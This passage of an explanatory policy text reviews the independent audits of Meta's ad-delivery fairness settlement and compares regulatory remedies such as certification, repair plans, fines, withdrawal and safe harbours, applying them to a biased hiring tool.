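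Guidehouse found that some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and that the calculations left out some views when Meta did not know a user's sex or location. It estimated that these problems could not have changed the result, even in the worst case. It also found that the results depended on how Meta estimated race. Meta used surnames and locations, as the CFPB had done for credit, with a 50% probability threshold. Guidehouse accepted that threshold as standard practice, so it did not count the choice against Meta. The review did not measure the side effects that Imana and colleagues found, such as ads reaching fewer people.

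If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the cause and say how it would meet the target in the next period. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute process, and if talks failed, a court could order any remedy the law allowed. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, but this was trivial for a company of its size, so the threat of returning to court was probably a much stronger incentive.

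Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system to job and credit ads. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, which cover less than half of the oversight period. There seems to have been no public announcement about whether oversight ended on schedule or whether Meta kept the system. The agreement required later reports but did not require anyone to publish them, so the lack of public information isn't evidence of a breach, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the improvement lasted.

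### What to do about a breach

A regulator can match the remedy to the strength of the evidence. The table shows how five remedies would apply to the hiring tool, which has a measured gap of 6 points with bounds of 1 and 11.

| Remedy | Evidence it should require | Result for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refused certification | the firm has not proved compliance | refused |
| Repair plan | the measured gap exceeds the tolerance | required |
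| Fine | the regulator has proved a breach | none |
| Withdrawal from use | the regulator has proved a breach that does serious harm | none |
| Safe harbour | the firm has proved compliance | unavailable |

Refusing a certificate suits products that nobody has to buy yet, because a wrong refusal delays a sale and the firm can return with more data. Refusal has little force if buyers don't need a certified product. It is much harsher if the law bans uncertified products, because it then works like a withdrawal.

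A repair plan can start on weaker evidence because its first step can be a larger test. It helps the people affected sooner than a lawsuit would, as long as it has a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Otherwise, a firm could keep producing plans while the gap remained. Meta's settlement included both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

Fines need to be larger when a breach is harder to prove. Suppose closing a 7.5-point gap would cost a firm $2 million. With 500 people tested per group, the regulator would prove the breach 17% of the time, so a firm that cared only about money would ignore any fine below about $12 million. With 5,000 people per group, a fine of about $2.2 million would be enough. Better testing can replace very large fines, but only if the regulator looks for breaches instead of waiting for complaints. New York City mostly waited for complaints when enforcing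 its hiring-tool law.

Withdrawal stops the harm immediately, but it also takes the tool away from everyone it serves well. It makes the most sense when each error is severe, as with a false match that leads to an arrest, or when a firm has repeatedly failed to carry out repairs. A regulator can often withdraw only the part that fails, for instance by banning police searches below a certain cutoff.

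A safe harbour rewards compliance by protecting a firm from some legal claims. Meta received one when the government released its existing claims and promised not to sue over the same allegations during the settlement, though private plaintiffs had made no such promise. Safe harbours give firms a reason to test voluntarily and share the results, which they may otherwise avoid for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

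A safe harbour also gives firms a strong reason to game the test. If a measured gap under 5 points were enough for protection, the firm with 20 unfair models would probably get it. A safe harbour should therefore require proof of compliance on a sample the auditor chose, and it should lapse when the firm changes the model or its cutoff. It should also cover only the gap the firm tested, because proving equal true positive rates for men and women does not show that those rates are equal across races, or that false positive rates are equal.
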